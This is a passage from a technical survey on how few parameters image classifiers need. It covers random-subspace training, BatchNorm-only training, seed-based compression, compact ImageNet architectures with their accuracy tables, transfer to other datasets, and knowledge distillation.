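This also helps explain why pruning leaves more weights in a larger network. Pruning can only remove individual weights, and a solution that depends on a few hundred combinations of weights may still involve nearly every weight.

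Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, trained small convolutional networks in several random subspaces of each dimension d and recorded how often a run reached a given error. The success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of d. They call the value of d at the jump the threshold training dimension.

Their explanation is geometric. Two flat sets with d and s dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions, generally meet if d + s is at least D. In the toy problem, 10 + 990 = 1,000. The good settings of a real network form a curved set of limited extent, so Larsen and colleagues use a result called Gordon's escape theorem, which replaces s with a measure of how large the set looks from the starting point. Imagine a sphere of radius 1 around θ₀, and project every good setting onto it. The Gaussian width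 of the projected set S is

G(S) = ½ × the average, over random vectors g, of the largest value of g · (x − y) for x and y in S

where g has D independent entries from the standard normal distribution. The threshold is then about D − G(S)². A network can succeed with few dimensions only if the good settings, seen from the start, take up nearly as many directions as there are weights.

One can estimate this width by hand for a bowl-shaped error surface. Let R be the distance from the starting point to the bottom of the bowl, and let r be how far one can move from the bottom in a given direction before the error exceeds the target. That direction adds roughly r²/(R² + r²) to the squared width. This is almost 1 for a very flat direction and almost 0 for a very steep one, so the threshold is roughly the number of steep directions.

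The geometry predicts that a stricter target raises the threshold, because fewer settings meet it, and that a better starting point lowers it, because the good settings are closer and look larger. Larsen and colleagues found both effects. When they trained all the weights for 4, 8 or 16 steps before switching to a random subspace, the network usually needed fewer dimensions to reach high accuracy, although one of their networks gained nothing on MNIST. But they could not calculate the width for a real network and had to infer it from the measured threshold, so the theory explains why there is a threshold but does not predict whether it will be 290 or 750.

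### Why the intrinsic dimension is not a minimum size

The 480-parameter network that the µNAS search found gets 81 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits wrong, while LeNet with 290 degrees of freedom gets about 1,100 wrong. The target accuracy for CIFAR-10 was even lower, at about 52%, which is 90% of LeNet's 58% baseline.

A higher accuracy target needs many more dimensions. The blog post *Training Networks in Random Subspaces* reports an early version of the experiment on a convolutional MNIST network with 21,840 parameters and 99.0% accuracy. The network reached 93.5% with 1,000 dimensions, 97.0% with 3,000 and 98.8% with 10,000. µNAS exceeded 98.8% with about 500 parameters.

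Training in a random subspace compares well with simply making the network smaller. In the same post, an ordinary convolutional network with 3,369 parameters reached 95.6%, less than the larger network reached with 3,000 free values. Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks directly and found that, at most levels of accuracy, even the best needed more parameters than the subspace method needed dimensions. Among convolutional networks the gap depended on the design, and some small ones came close to the subspace results, so a good design can make up for having few spare weights.

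Fixing the random directions in advance also limits accuracy. Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 250 directions. Its accuracy was 37.2% with fixed directions, 54.64% with new directions drawn at every step, and 81.4% with ordinary training. Redrawing the directions doesn't give a smaller description of the network, however, because the final weights depend on the 250 coefficients from every step, not only the last.

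A network trained with few degrees of freedom is still the same size. To classify a digit, the 290-dimensional LeNet uses all 44,426 weights and does as much arithmetic as a LeNet trained in the ordinary way. No single one of the 290 trained numbers corresponds to a stroke or a shape.

### Training only the normalisation layers

Some degrees of freedom are far more useful than others. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each filter's output to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The layer then multiplies the result by a trained number γ and adds a trained number β. These two numbers per filter make up a tiny share of a network's parameters.

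Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only the BatchNorm parameters γ and β and left every other weight at its random starting value. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters, reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 8,300 trained parameters, compared with 93.3% when all its parameters were trainable. ResNet-866 reached 82% with about 65,000.

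When Frankle and colleagues instead trained two randomly chosen weights per filter, accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower. To match the accuracy from training γ and β, they had to train 8 to 16 random weights per filter. One reason seems to be that γ can switch off a whole filter, so training can keep the useful random filters and discard many of the rest. In ResNet-110, 27% of the γ values ended up very close to zero, and setting such values to exactly zero did not reduce accuracy.

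Networks with more random filters did better, and ResNet-14 reached only 48%. But learning the filters still gives higher accuracy for a similar number of trainable parameters. Frankle and colleagues fully trained small ResNets with about as many parameters in total as the large ResNets had γ and β values. The small networks were more accurate, by 5 to 10 points at best. On ImageNet, training only γ and β in a 200-layer network gave 32% top-5 accuracy. Training the classification head as well, which adds about 2 million trainable parameters, raised this to 57%.

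### Storing a seed and a few thousand coefficients

Later work turned random subspaces into a practical way to store and send networks. *PRANC* (Nooralinejad, Abbasi and colleagues, 2022) builds a network's weights as a weighted sum of many random networks. A device that receives the random seed and the coefficients can regenerate the random networks and compute the sum. It can also rebuild one filter at a time, apply it and discard it, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

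Training has to take place inside the subspace. Nooralinejad and colleagues also took a CIFAR-10 network with 84.8% accuracy and found the combination of 10,000 random networks closest to its weights. The result was 10.0% accurate, no better than guessing. Good settings are spread over many directions, but any particular one almost certainly lies far from a given random subspace. The coefficients are also useless without the right seed. Changing the seed slightly reduced one network's accuracy from 74.0% to 9.4%.

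*MCNC* (Thrash, Abbasi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the flat subspace with a curved one. The method divides the weights into blocks and feeds a few trained numbers per block into a fixed random network. The network's sine functions bend the reachable region so that it passes near more of the possible settings. On MNIST, this reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for a flat version. The method works better still when combined with low-rank matrices, which express a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. The table below compares both methods with µNAS on CIFAR-10, using this combination for MCNC. It lists the normalisation values separately because neither method compresses them.

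| Method | Weights in the running network | Stored coefficients | Normalisation values | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRANC, ResNet-56 | 853,018 | 5,000 | 8,128 | 76.9% |
| MCNC, ResNet-56 | 853,018 | 5,590 | 8,128 | 81.5% |
| PRANC, ResNet-20 | 269,722 | 10,000 | 2,752 | 81.5% |
| MCNC, ResNet-20 | 269,722 | 9,640 | 2,752 | 83.9% |
| µNAS | 11,400 | 11,400 | counted with the weights | 86.5% |

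ResNet-20 reaches 88.9% with ordinary training, and PRANC exceeds 90% of that accuracy with 10,000 coefficients. Li and colleagues had estimated that a 20-layer ResNet would need 20,000 to 50,000, so the measured dimension depends on the training method as well as the task. µNAS is more accurate than either method while storing fewer numbers, and the network it runs is more than 20 times smaller.

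Both methods can beat pruning when the stored model must be extremely small. A ResNet-20 pruned to 12,238 weights reached 76.0%, and it also has to store their positions. The advantage disappears with milder compression. On a small vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches), the better of two pruning methods scored 81.6% at half the original size, and MCNC scored 80.0%.

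The untrained part of the network also contributes to these results. When Thrash and colleagues widened the hidden layers of an MNIST network from 16 to 512 units while keeping the number of trained values fixed, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.2%. A count of stored coefficients leaves out this contribution, because a seed can generate any number of random weights without additional storage.

### Results on ImageNet, and directions learned from data

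Both methods were tested on larger photographs from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The baseline, a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, reaches 82.1% accuracy. PRANC reached 61.1% with 100,000 coefficients and 67.3% with 200,000. MCNC with low-rank matrices reached 71.7% at 1% of the original size and 76.9% at 2%, or about 225,000 values. Only the last result exceeds 73.9%, which is 90% of the baseline's accuracy.

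On the full ImageNet benchmark, Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, trained ResNet-18 to 69.72% accuracy by varying far fewer numbers, only 120. Ordinary training reached 69.79%. However, they took their 120 directions from an earlier training run instead of choosing them at random. They first trained the network in the ordinary way for 60 passes through the data, saved its weights three times per pass, and extracted the directions in which the weights had moved most. Then they went back to the starting point and trained again, using only those directions.

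The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on which directions are chosen. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer ResNet reached 58.35% accuracy when trained in a fixed random subspace of 7,982 dimensions. With 15 directions taken from an earlier training run, it reached 85.18%, slightly more than the 83.84% from ordinary training. Larsen and colleagues choose directions by a similar method, which they call lottery subspaces. Their networks matched full training with only 20 to 60 dimensions, although both the subspace and full training runs lasted just three to five passes through the data.

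The number of dimensions no longer measures what the task requires if the directions come from earlier training. For any trained network, the straight line from its starting weights to its final weights has one dimension and contains a solution, so a single number is enough to find it. But the information about the task is in the line's direction, which takes as many numbers to write down as the network has weights.

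Training again can still improve on the first run. On CIFAR-100, one network had reached 64.57% accuracy when Li, Tan and colleagues stopped saving its weights. Training again in 40 directions derived from those weights reached 76.34%, close to the 76.76% of a full run. But unlike random directions, these can't be regenerated from a seed, so they must be stored. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the 120 directions contain about 1.4 billion numbers, 120 times as many as the network itself. Because these directions aren't random, the result is compatible with the 2018 finding that 500,000 random directions were too few for SqueezeNet.

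## ImageNet models with fewer than five million parameters

On ImageNet-1k, small networks reach about 48% top-1 accuracy with 0.27 million parameters, 66% with one million, 75% with 2.3 million and 78% with 4.9 million. Even the smallest of these is far more accurate than random guessing, which would score 0.1%. But it misclassifies about half the photographs, and it has more than 500 times as many parameters as the digit classifier that exceeds 99% accuracy on MNIST.

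### Three ways to build cheaper layers

SqueezeNet did poorly in the random-subspace experiments, but it does well for its size when training can change all its weights. Forrest Iandola and colleagues designed it in 2016 to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, with a fiftieth of the parameters (1.25 million instead of about 60 million).

Most of the saving comes from squeeze layers. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights for every input channel, so SqueezeNet first reduces the number of channels with 1 × 1 filters, which mix the channels at each position separately. The first squeeze module reduces 96 channels to 16, then applies 64 filters of 1 × 1 and 64 of 3 × 3. With biases, the three steps use 1,552 + 1,088 + 9,280 = 11,920 parameters. An ordinary layer with 128 filters of 3 × 3 on the original 96 channels would use 110,720.

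Google's MobileNet (2017) popularized another technique, the depthwise separable convolution. An ordinary convolution detects spatial patterns and combines channels in one step. A depthwise separable convolution splits this work into a depthwise step, which applies a single 3 × 3 filter to each channel, followed by a pointwise step, which combines the channels with 1 × 1 filters. The table gives the number of weights, excluding biases, in a layer with 128 input and 128 output channels.

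| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3 × 3 convolution | 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 | 147,456 |
| Depthwise step | 3 × 3 × 128 | 1,152 |
| Pointwise step | 128 × 128 | 16,384 |
| Both steps together | | 17,536 |

The separable layer is 8.4 times smaller, and the factor approaches 9 as layers get wider. It also does 8.4 times less arithmetic, because each weight still acts once at every position. But it is less flexible, because it has only 128 patterns of size 3 × 3, while the ordinary layer can use a different one for each of the 16,384 pairs of input and output channels.

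MobileNetV2 (2018) introduced the inverted bottleneck, in which a 1 × 1 layer expands the channels, often sixfold, a depthwise layer filters them, and another 1 × 1 layer narrows them again. Widening the data before filtering is practical because the depthwise layer takes little computation. SqueezeNet instead narrows the data before filtering, because its filters take more computation.

EfficientNet-B0 (2019, 5.32 million parameters) has several such blocks with 192 channels and 5 × 5 filters. Expanding 192 channels to 1,152 takes 221,184 weights, filtering them takes 28,800, and narrowing them back takes another 221,184. The total is 471,168, about half of the 921,600 in an ordinary 5 × 5 layer on 192 channels, although the block filters six times as many channels. In *Where Global Context and Weight Sharing Work in Compact Vision Backbones*, Schroeder (2026) reports 582,384 weights for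 the whole block. The rest belong to a small side network that strengthens some channels and weakens others, depending on the picture.

The full-width MobileNetV2 reaches 72.0% with 3.4 million parameters, according to the comparison in *iFormer* (2025). *MobileNetV4* (2024) introduced a more general form of the inverted bottleneck, and its smallest network reaches 73.8% with 3.8 million.

Below two million parameters, the later MobileNets did worse than the first. A half-width MobileNetV1 has 1.3 million parameters and scores 61.7%. A narrow MobileNetV2 with 1.7 million scores 60.3%, and a narrow MobileNetV3 with 1.6 million scores 58.0%. The later versions were designed to save computation more than storage. V1 does 110 million multiply-adds per image, compared with 59 million for V2 and 23 million for V3.

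### EtinyNet and 4-bit weights

Microcontrollers often have only one megabyte of storage, which tightly limits the number of weights a model can have. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) noticed in *EtinyNet* that depthwise layers usually hold only about 5% of a small network's parameters but contribute a lot to its accuracy. They therefore built blocks with one pointwise layer between two depthwise layers, instead of the usual one depthwise layer between two pointwise layers. With 128 channels throughout, this raises the ratio of depthwise to pointwise weights from 3.5% to 14%.

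The larger EtinyNet reaches 65.5% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.98 million parameters, and the smaller one reaches 62.2% with 0.68 million. Replacing EtinyNet's new blocks with inverted bottlenecks, at a similar parameter count, lowered accuracy by up to 2.4 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues then reduced the weights to 4 bits, which allow at most 16 different values. An existing method, DoReFa, scales each layer's weights to a fixed range and rounds them to evenly spaced levels. This wastes most of the levels when a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero. In one late layer of EtinyNet, nearly 60% of the weights became exactly zero, and the layer used only 5 of its 16 levels.

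Their own method first divides each weight W by the spread of its layer:

W′ = W / (λ × standard deviation of the layer's weights)

A smooth function then maps W′ into the range from −1 to 1, and the method rounds its output to the nearest multiple of 1/7. The method learns λ along with the weights, so each layer can have a scale that uses more of the levels. After 40 more passes through the training photographs, the smaller EtinyNet scored 57.0% in 4 bits, compared with 45.3% for DoReFa. The 4-bit EtinyNet takes up 340 kilobytes, while SqueezeNet at 32 bits takes up 5 megabytes and scored 55.5% in the random-subspace experiments.

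### Thirteen tiny networks with the same training

In *Tiny Test Models*, Ross Wightman, who maintains the timm library of vision models, describes 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1k with one recipe, which makes them easier to compare than networks from different projects. He intended them for testing software, and most have a single block at each stage. He trained them on 160 × 160 pixel images, and most score a little higher at 192 × 192. The table lists seven of them at 192 × 192. Its last two columns show the number of features entering the classification head and the head's share of the network.

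| Network | Type | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy | Features | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| test_convnext | Depthwise convolutions | 0.27 million | 48.5% | 64 | 24% |
| test_resnet | Ordinary convolutions | 0.47 million | 42.4% | 96 | 21% |
| test_vit2 | Transformer | 0.46 million | 43.5% | 64 | 14% |
| test_byobnet | Mixed convolutions | 0.46 million | 46.7% | 256 | 56% |
| test_convnext2 | Depthwise convolutions | 0.48 million | 53.6% | 128 | 27% |
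| test_convnext3 | Depthwise convolutions | 0.47 million | 54.6% | 128 | 27% |
| test_vit3 | Transformer | 0.93 million | 58.1% | 96 | 10% |

The accuracy of the best network at each size rises 6.0 percentage points between 0.27 and 0.47 million parameters, and another 3.6 points by 0.93 million. The first increase takes about 66 more parameters for each additional photograph classified correctly, and the second takes about 260.

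Networks of nearly the same size can differ more in accuracy than the smallest and largest networks in the table, which are less than 10 points apart. The five with 0.46 to 0.48 million parameters range from 42.4% to 54.6%, a gap of 12 points. test_convnext, with 0.27 million parameters, is more accurate than three of these five.

Small design choices also affect accuracy. Wightman trained four versions of another network, test_efficientnet, that differ only in how they normalise values between layers. Each has 0.36 million parameters, and their scores range from 44.4% to 47.2%.

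At 8 bits per weight, test_convnext3 would take up 470 kilobytes and score at most 54.6%, making it larger and less accurate than the 4-bit EtinyNet, which takes up 340 kilobytes. When storage is this limited, a model with many low-precision weights seems to be more accurate than one with fewer high-precision weights.

### The cost of naming a thousand classes

A classification head is a fully connected layer, so with d features and 1,000 classes it has 1,000 × (d + 1) parameters. The head of test_byobnet takes in 256 features and therefore has 257,000 parameters, which leaves about 203,000 for the layers that process the picture. The head of test_convnext takes in only 64 features and has 65,000 parameters, which leaves almost the same number for the other layers, about 205,000. test_convnext scores 1.8 points higher, so the 192,000 extra parameters in test_byobnet's head appear to improve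 accuracy very little.

The final layer also holds a large share of the parameters in larger networks. EtinyNet's final layer takes in 512 features and has 513,000 parameters, which is 53% of the network's total. In the smaller version of EtinyNet, the share is 57%. SqueezeNet's final layer also has 513,000 parameters, or 41% of its total.

The head also explains why published sizes for the same network sometimes differ. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on plant diseases, and *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), on tree bark, both list the smallest MobileNetV4 at about 2.5 million parameters instead of 3.8 million. The difference of 1.3 million is the size of a 1,000-class head on 1,280 features. A classifier for a few diseases or tree species needs a much smaller head, so the whole network is about two-thirds the size even though its other layers are the same.

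ImageNet models therefore need more parameters than CIFAR-10 models partly because ImageNet has more categories. A ten-class head on 256 features has 2,570 parameters, a hundredth as many as the ImageNet version. The number of categories does not explain the whole gap, though, because even without its head, test_convnext has 18 times as many parameters as the 11,400-parameter network that reaches 86% on CIFAR-10.

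### The best accuracy at each size

Only a few designs from 2025 and 2026 are this small. In *AtomNet*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed networks for microcontrollers by measuring the storage, working memory and time each kind of operation takes on the chip. Early layers handle large feature maps and run short of working memory, while late layers have many channels and run short of storage. AtomNet therefore uses plain depthwise separable layers early on. Its later blocks apply the depthwise filter before increasing the number of channels.

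In one comparison, all the networks take up about 1,000 kilobytes. The mixed design scored 66.7%, against 65.6% with only separable layers, 63.8% with only the later kind of block, and 60.8% for an earlier network built from inverted bottlenecks. AtomNet stores each weight in one byte (8 bits), so it can't have more parameters than bytes of storage.

Most of the other results in the table below come from comparisons in *EfficientViM* (2024) and *iFormer*. All the networks were trained on ImageNet-1k's own training photographs, and none of the descriptions mentions a teacher network. "Passes" means passes through the training photographs, and a dash marks an unreported detail.

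| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy | Input size (pixels) | Passes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| test_convnext | 2024 | 0.27 | 48.5% | 192 | – | *Tiny Test Models* |
| test_convnext3 | 2024 | 0.47 | 54.6% | 192 | – | *Tiny Test Models* |
| EtinyNet-0.75 | 2022 | 0.68 | 62.2% | 224 | 300 | Xu and colleagues |
| test_vit3 | 2024 | 0.93 | 58.1% | 192 | – | *Tiny Test Models* |
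| EtinyNet-1.0 | 2022 | 0.98 | 65.5% | 224 | 300 | Xu and colleagues |
| AtomNet, 1,019 KB | 2025 | at most 1.04 | 66.7% | – | – | Dong and colleagues |
| MobileNetV1, half width | 2017 | 1.3 | 61.7% | – | – | Xu and colleagues |
| EMO-1M | 2023 | 1.3 | 71.5% | 224 | 300 | *EfficientViM* |
| MobileViTV2-0.5 | 2022 | 1.4 | 70.2% | 256 | 300 | *EfficientViM* |
| AtomNet, 1,925 KB | 2025 | at most 1.97 | 73.0% | – | – | Dong and colleagues |
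| EMO-2M | 2023 | 2.3 | 75.1% | 224 | 300 | *EfficientViM* |
| iFormer-T | 2025 | 2.9 | 74.1% | 224 | 300 | *iFormer* |
| MobileViTV2-0.75 | 2022 | 2.9 | 75.6% | 256 | 300 | *EfficientViM* |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 3.4 | 72.0% | 224 | 500 | *iFormer* |
| ConvNeXtV2-A | 2023 | 3.7 | 76.2% | 224 | 300 | *EfficientViM* |
| MobileNetV4-Conv-S | 2024 | 3.8 | 73.8% | 224 | 500 | *iFormer* |
| EfficientMod-XXS | 2024 | 4.7 | 76.0% | 224 | 300 | *EfficientViM* |
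| MobileViTV2-1.0 | 2022 | 4.9 | 78.1% | 256 | 300 | *EfficientViM* |

The later EMO-1M has about as many parameters as SqueezeNet but is 16 percentage points more accurate. EMO-2M classifies three-quarters of the photographs correctly, about as many as the ResNet-50 with roughly 25 million parameters in Guo's study of label errors.

The newest networks lead the table only at about one million parameters. iFormer-T has as many parameters as MobileViTV2-0.75 from 2022 and is 1.5 points less accurate, although it takes smaller images. AtomNet is less accurate than the EMO networks, but it has to run in less than half a megabyte of working memory, and its scores include any accuracy lost to 8-bit storage. On the chip with 256 kilobytes of working memory, the 8-bit EtinyNet scored 64.7% and AtomNet 66.7%.

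Designers now mostly try to make networks fast, even if that takes more parameters. The smallest network in *CPUBone* (2026) has 10.4 million parameters. It classifies a picture in 24 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and reaches 77.6% accuracy. EfficientFormerV2-S0 has a third as many parameters, but takes 36 milliseconds and reaches 73.7%. The smallest EfficientViM, also built for speed, has 6.7 million parameters.

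The networks that reach the highest accuracy with few parameters tend to do a lot of arithmetic. EMO and MobileViTV2 combine convolutions with attention, which lets each position in the picture use information from distant ones. MobileViTV2-1.0 needs 1.84 billion multiply-adds per picture. MobileNetV3-Large at three-quarters width has 4.0 million parameters and scores 4.8 points lower than MobileViTV2-1.0, but it does a twelfth of the arithmetic.

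The MobileViTV2 networks share a design and a training length, so they show more clearly than the table as a whole how many parameters extra accuracy requires. Going from 1.4 to 2.9 million parameters adds 5.4 points, or about 560 parameters for each additional photograph classified correctly. Going to 4.9 million adds another 2.5 points, at 1,600 parameters per photograph, and going to 7.5 million adds 1.5 more, at about 3,500.

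### Accuracy that costs no parameters

Some of the differences in the table come from training and image size. Larger images show more detail, and a convolutional network needs no extra weights to process them. Going from 160 to 192 pixels raised test_vit3's accuracy from 56.9% to 58.1%. Longer training also helps a little. In *EfficientViM*, training for 450 passes over the data instead of 300 added 0.2 to 0.6 points, although these networks all have more than five million parameters.

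Training with a teacher model raises accuracy further, from 73.7% to 75.7% for EfficientFormerV2-S0 and from 75.6% to 76.7% for FastViT-T8, which has 3.6 million parameters. Published tables don't always separate results obtained with a teacher from those obtained without one. *iFormer*'s main comparison lists SwiftFormer-XS at 75.7% without indicating that it had a teacher, but *EfficientViM* lists the same score among results obtained with one. The table above therefore omits SwiftFormer-XS.

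Some networks lose almost no accuracy when their layers share weights, but Schroeder found sharing hard to introduce after training. EfficientNet-B0 scored 72.9% after 88 passes over the training data. In a stage with four consecutive blocks, Schroeder then made the fourth block reuse the weights of the second. This reduced the network to 4.74 million parameters, but accuracy fell to 28.3%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics on 1,000 pictures raised accuracy to 60.1%, and one more pass of training raised it to 70.9%.

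Sharing weights more widely, across three stages, gave 66.1% accuracy with 3.85 million parameters, nearly 8 points below the MobileNetV4 of the same size, although a single pass may be too short for the shared weights to settle. Schroeder also tried averaging the blocks' weights, but the network reached only 17.0% even with new statistics. Adding attention to the unshared network raised its accuracy from 72.9% to 73.9% in a matched run.

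### A result that belongs to another benchmark

*DeepTraverse* (Guo and Hansen, 2025) reports 71.5% accuracy on "ImageNet-64" with 0.59 million parameters. That would be far ahead of every other network of its size on the full ImageNet, but the only 64-pixel dataset the paper describes is Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The parameter counts also show that their comparison did not use 1,000 classes. It lists ResNet-20 at 0.28 million parameters. With ten classes, ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million. Its head takes in 64 features, so 200 classes would bring the total to 0.28 million and 1,000 classes would bring it to about 0.33 million. Their result of 83.2% on "ImageNet-1k" with 5.04 million parameters comes from a subset of 100 classes, so neither figure belongs in the table.

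### Do the scores carry over to other pictures?

Most people who use a small network want it to recognise something other than ImageNet's thousand classes. In *Beyond ImageNet*, Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) trained 11 small networks from scratch on seven datasets, for 100 passes each. They adjusted most of the networks to about 2.5 million parameters. One of the datasets was Imagenette, about 13,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, which they used in place of full ImageNet.

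| Network | Imagenette | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | Dog breeds | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | 89.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 54.8% | 57.8% |
| EfficientNet | 88.8% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 63.8% | 59.7% |
| GhostNet | 86.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 55.2% | 41.3% |
| MobileNet | 86.2% | 75.7% | 78.8% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| TinyNet | 85.3% | 78.2% | 74.4% | 29.6% | 50.7% |
| MobileOne | 81.4% | 74.6% | 79.1% | 46.7% | 43.5% |
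| ConvNeXt | 76.1% | 68.9% | 78.6% | 31.0% | 32.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy on fine-grained or medical pictures. Their results support a weaker version of this claim. Across all 11 networks, the ranking on Imagenette has a correlation of 0.56 to 0.68 with the rankings on five of the six other datasets (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation). The correlation is only 0.20 for skin lesions, but there the best and worst networks are just six points apart. There are also exceptions, such as TinyNet, which is close to MobileNet on Imagenette but 28 points behind it on dog breeds.

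To compare the networks overall, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the accuracies on each dataset so that the worst network got 0 and the best got 1. They then averaged each network's rescaled scores and subtracted half their variance to penalise uneven performance. EfficientNet came first with 0.962, followed by ConvMixer with 0.853, and ConvNeXt came last with 0.070.

ConvNeXt's last place is surprising because designs of this type were the best of their size among Wightman's tiny networks on the full ImageNet. It also came last on Imagenette, so the choice of dataset is probably not the main reason. The shared training recipe may have suited it badly, or it may need more images than the smaller datasets provide. A ranking of designs trained from scratch therefore partly measures how well each one works with a particular recipe.

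People usually fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet, which means training it further on their own pictures. In *BarkNet-Lite*, the fine-tuned MobileNetV4-Conv-Small identified tree species from their bark with 96.9% accuracy. A network of about 3 million parameters, designed for bark and never trained on ImageNet, averaged 96.6% over five runs, and the difference is too small to show which is more accurate. Larger pretrained networks did better, up to 98.9% with 9.8 million parameters.

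On plant diseases, *AgroVisNet* reached 99.5% accuracy with 0.29 million parameters, while six pretrained networks with 2.5 to 4.9 million scored between 98.9% and 99.3%. The ranking of those six had little to do with their ImageNet accuracy. EfficientFormerV2-S0 came first among them, ahead of FastViT-T8, which beats it on ImageNet both with and without a teacher. Every network gets nearly all the pictures right, so these small gaps may be due to chance. But the task clearly doesn't need millions of parameters, since a network about as large as test_convnext, which misclassifies half of ImageNet, is enough.

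## Distillation: what a large teacher adds to a small classifier

Training with a teacher raised the accuracy of two small ImageNet networks, EfficientFormerV2-S0 and FastViT-T8, by one to two points without adding parameters. In other experiments, the gain at a fixed size ranges from less than one point to more than ten. Most of the evidence suggests that the small network already has enough parameters to reach the higher accuracy, and that the teacher helps training find good weights.

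### Soft labels and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. A classifier computes a score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here q_i is the probability of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order.

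Suppose a classifier has only three classes, the digits 2, 3 and 7. Two pictures both show a 2, but the first looks a little like a 3 and the second a little like a 7. The teacher's scores for the three classes are 8, 4 and 0 for the first picture, and 8, 0 and 4 for the second.

| Label | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, both pictures | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First picture, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
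| First picture, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Second picture, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

At T = 1 the teacher's output is almost the same as the hard label, so a student would learn little more from it. At T = 4 the output clearly shows the resemblance to a 3 or a 7. Suppose the student starts by giving each class a probability of one third. Training changes each score in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. With the hard label, it lowers the scores for 3 and 7 equally. With the soft label for the first picture, it lowers the score for 7 nearly three times as much as the score for 3. Soft labels also indicate which pictures are ambiguous. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that high probabilities for several classes suggest that a picture lies near the boundary between them.

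The student usually learns from both kinds of label, with the loss

L = (1 − w) × T² × H(p, q at temperature T) + w × H(y, q at temperature 1)

where p is the teacher's softened output, y is the hard label, q is the student's output, and H(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q equals p. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small w. The factor T² is there because the training signal from soft labels shrinks roughly as 1/T², and without it a change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. After training, the student runs at T = 1 and no longer needs the teacher.

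On MNIST, a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A student with two hidden layers of 800 units (1.28 million parameters) made 146 errors when trained on hard labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20, a gain of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. Hinton and colleagues trained another student without any 3s. After they raised its bias for that class, it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, so the soft labels for other digits must have contained a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like.

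However, the student trained on hard labels was a weak baseline because it had no regularisation (measures that stop a network from memorising its training set), while the teacher was trained with regularisation and shifted copies of the digits. On MNIST, better training data can reduce errors about as much as a teacher does. A network with 800 hidden units in total gets down to 0.7% errors without a teacher if its training set includes distorted digits.

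### Shallow students and convolution

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) had already trained students to match a teacher's scores directly, as distillation effectively does at very high temperatures. Their CIFAR-10 student had a single convolutional layer followed by 30,000 hidden units, with about 70 million parameters. It reached 78.2% accuracy when trained on the labels and 85.8% when trained to imitate four deeper convolutional networks.

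The student also trained on a million extra unlabelled pictures that the teacher had scored, and it was much larger than its teachers, so the teacher was not the only difference. Ba and Caruana put one teacher at about 35,000 parameters, but that teacher had three layers of 128 filters, and a single 3 × 3 layer with 128 input and 128 output channels has 147,456 weights. A later count of 2.1 million is far more plausible.

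That count comes from a better-controlled comparison by Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* Their teacher was an ensemble of 16 deep networks with 83.4 million parameters in total and 93.8% accuracy. They used no extra images, applied the same kinds of random distortion to every network's training images, and searched automatically for good training settings both with and without the teacher. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. For students without convolution, it gives the best result from networks with one to five hidden layers.

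| Convolutional layers | Labels only, 10 million parameters | With teacher, 10 million | Gain (points) | With teacher, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.4% | – | 66.8% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% | 2.7 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 1.1 | 87.9% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.7 | 90.7% |
| 4 | 91.75% | 92.6% | 0.85 | 91.3% |

The one-layer student gained 2.7 points here and 7.6 in Ba and Caruana's experiment, so the extra pictures and the weaker baseline probably account for much of the earlier gain. A teacher helps poorly designed students most, but it doesn't make up for the poor design. Without convolution, no student reached 75% accuracy, even with 31.6 million parameters. A student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters scored slightly lower than one with two convolutional layers and one million parameters.

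### Long training on matched crops

On ImageNet, the gain depends heavily on how the student trains. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, distilled a very wide 152-layer network with 83.0% top-1 accuracy into a 25-million-parameter ResNet-50. They trained the student only on the teacher's probabilities, not the hard labels.

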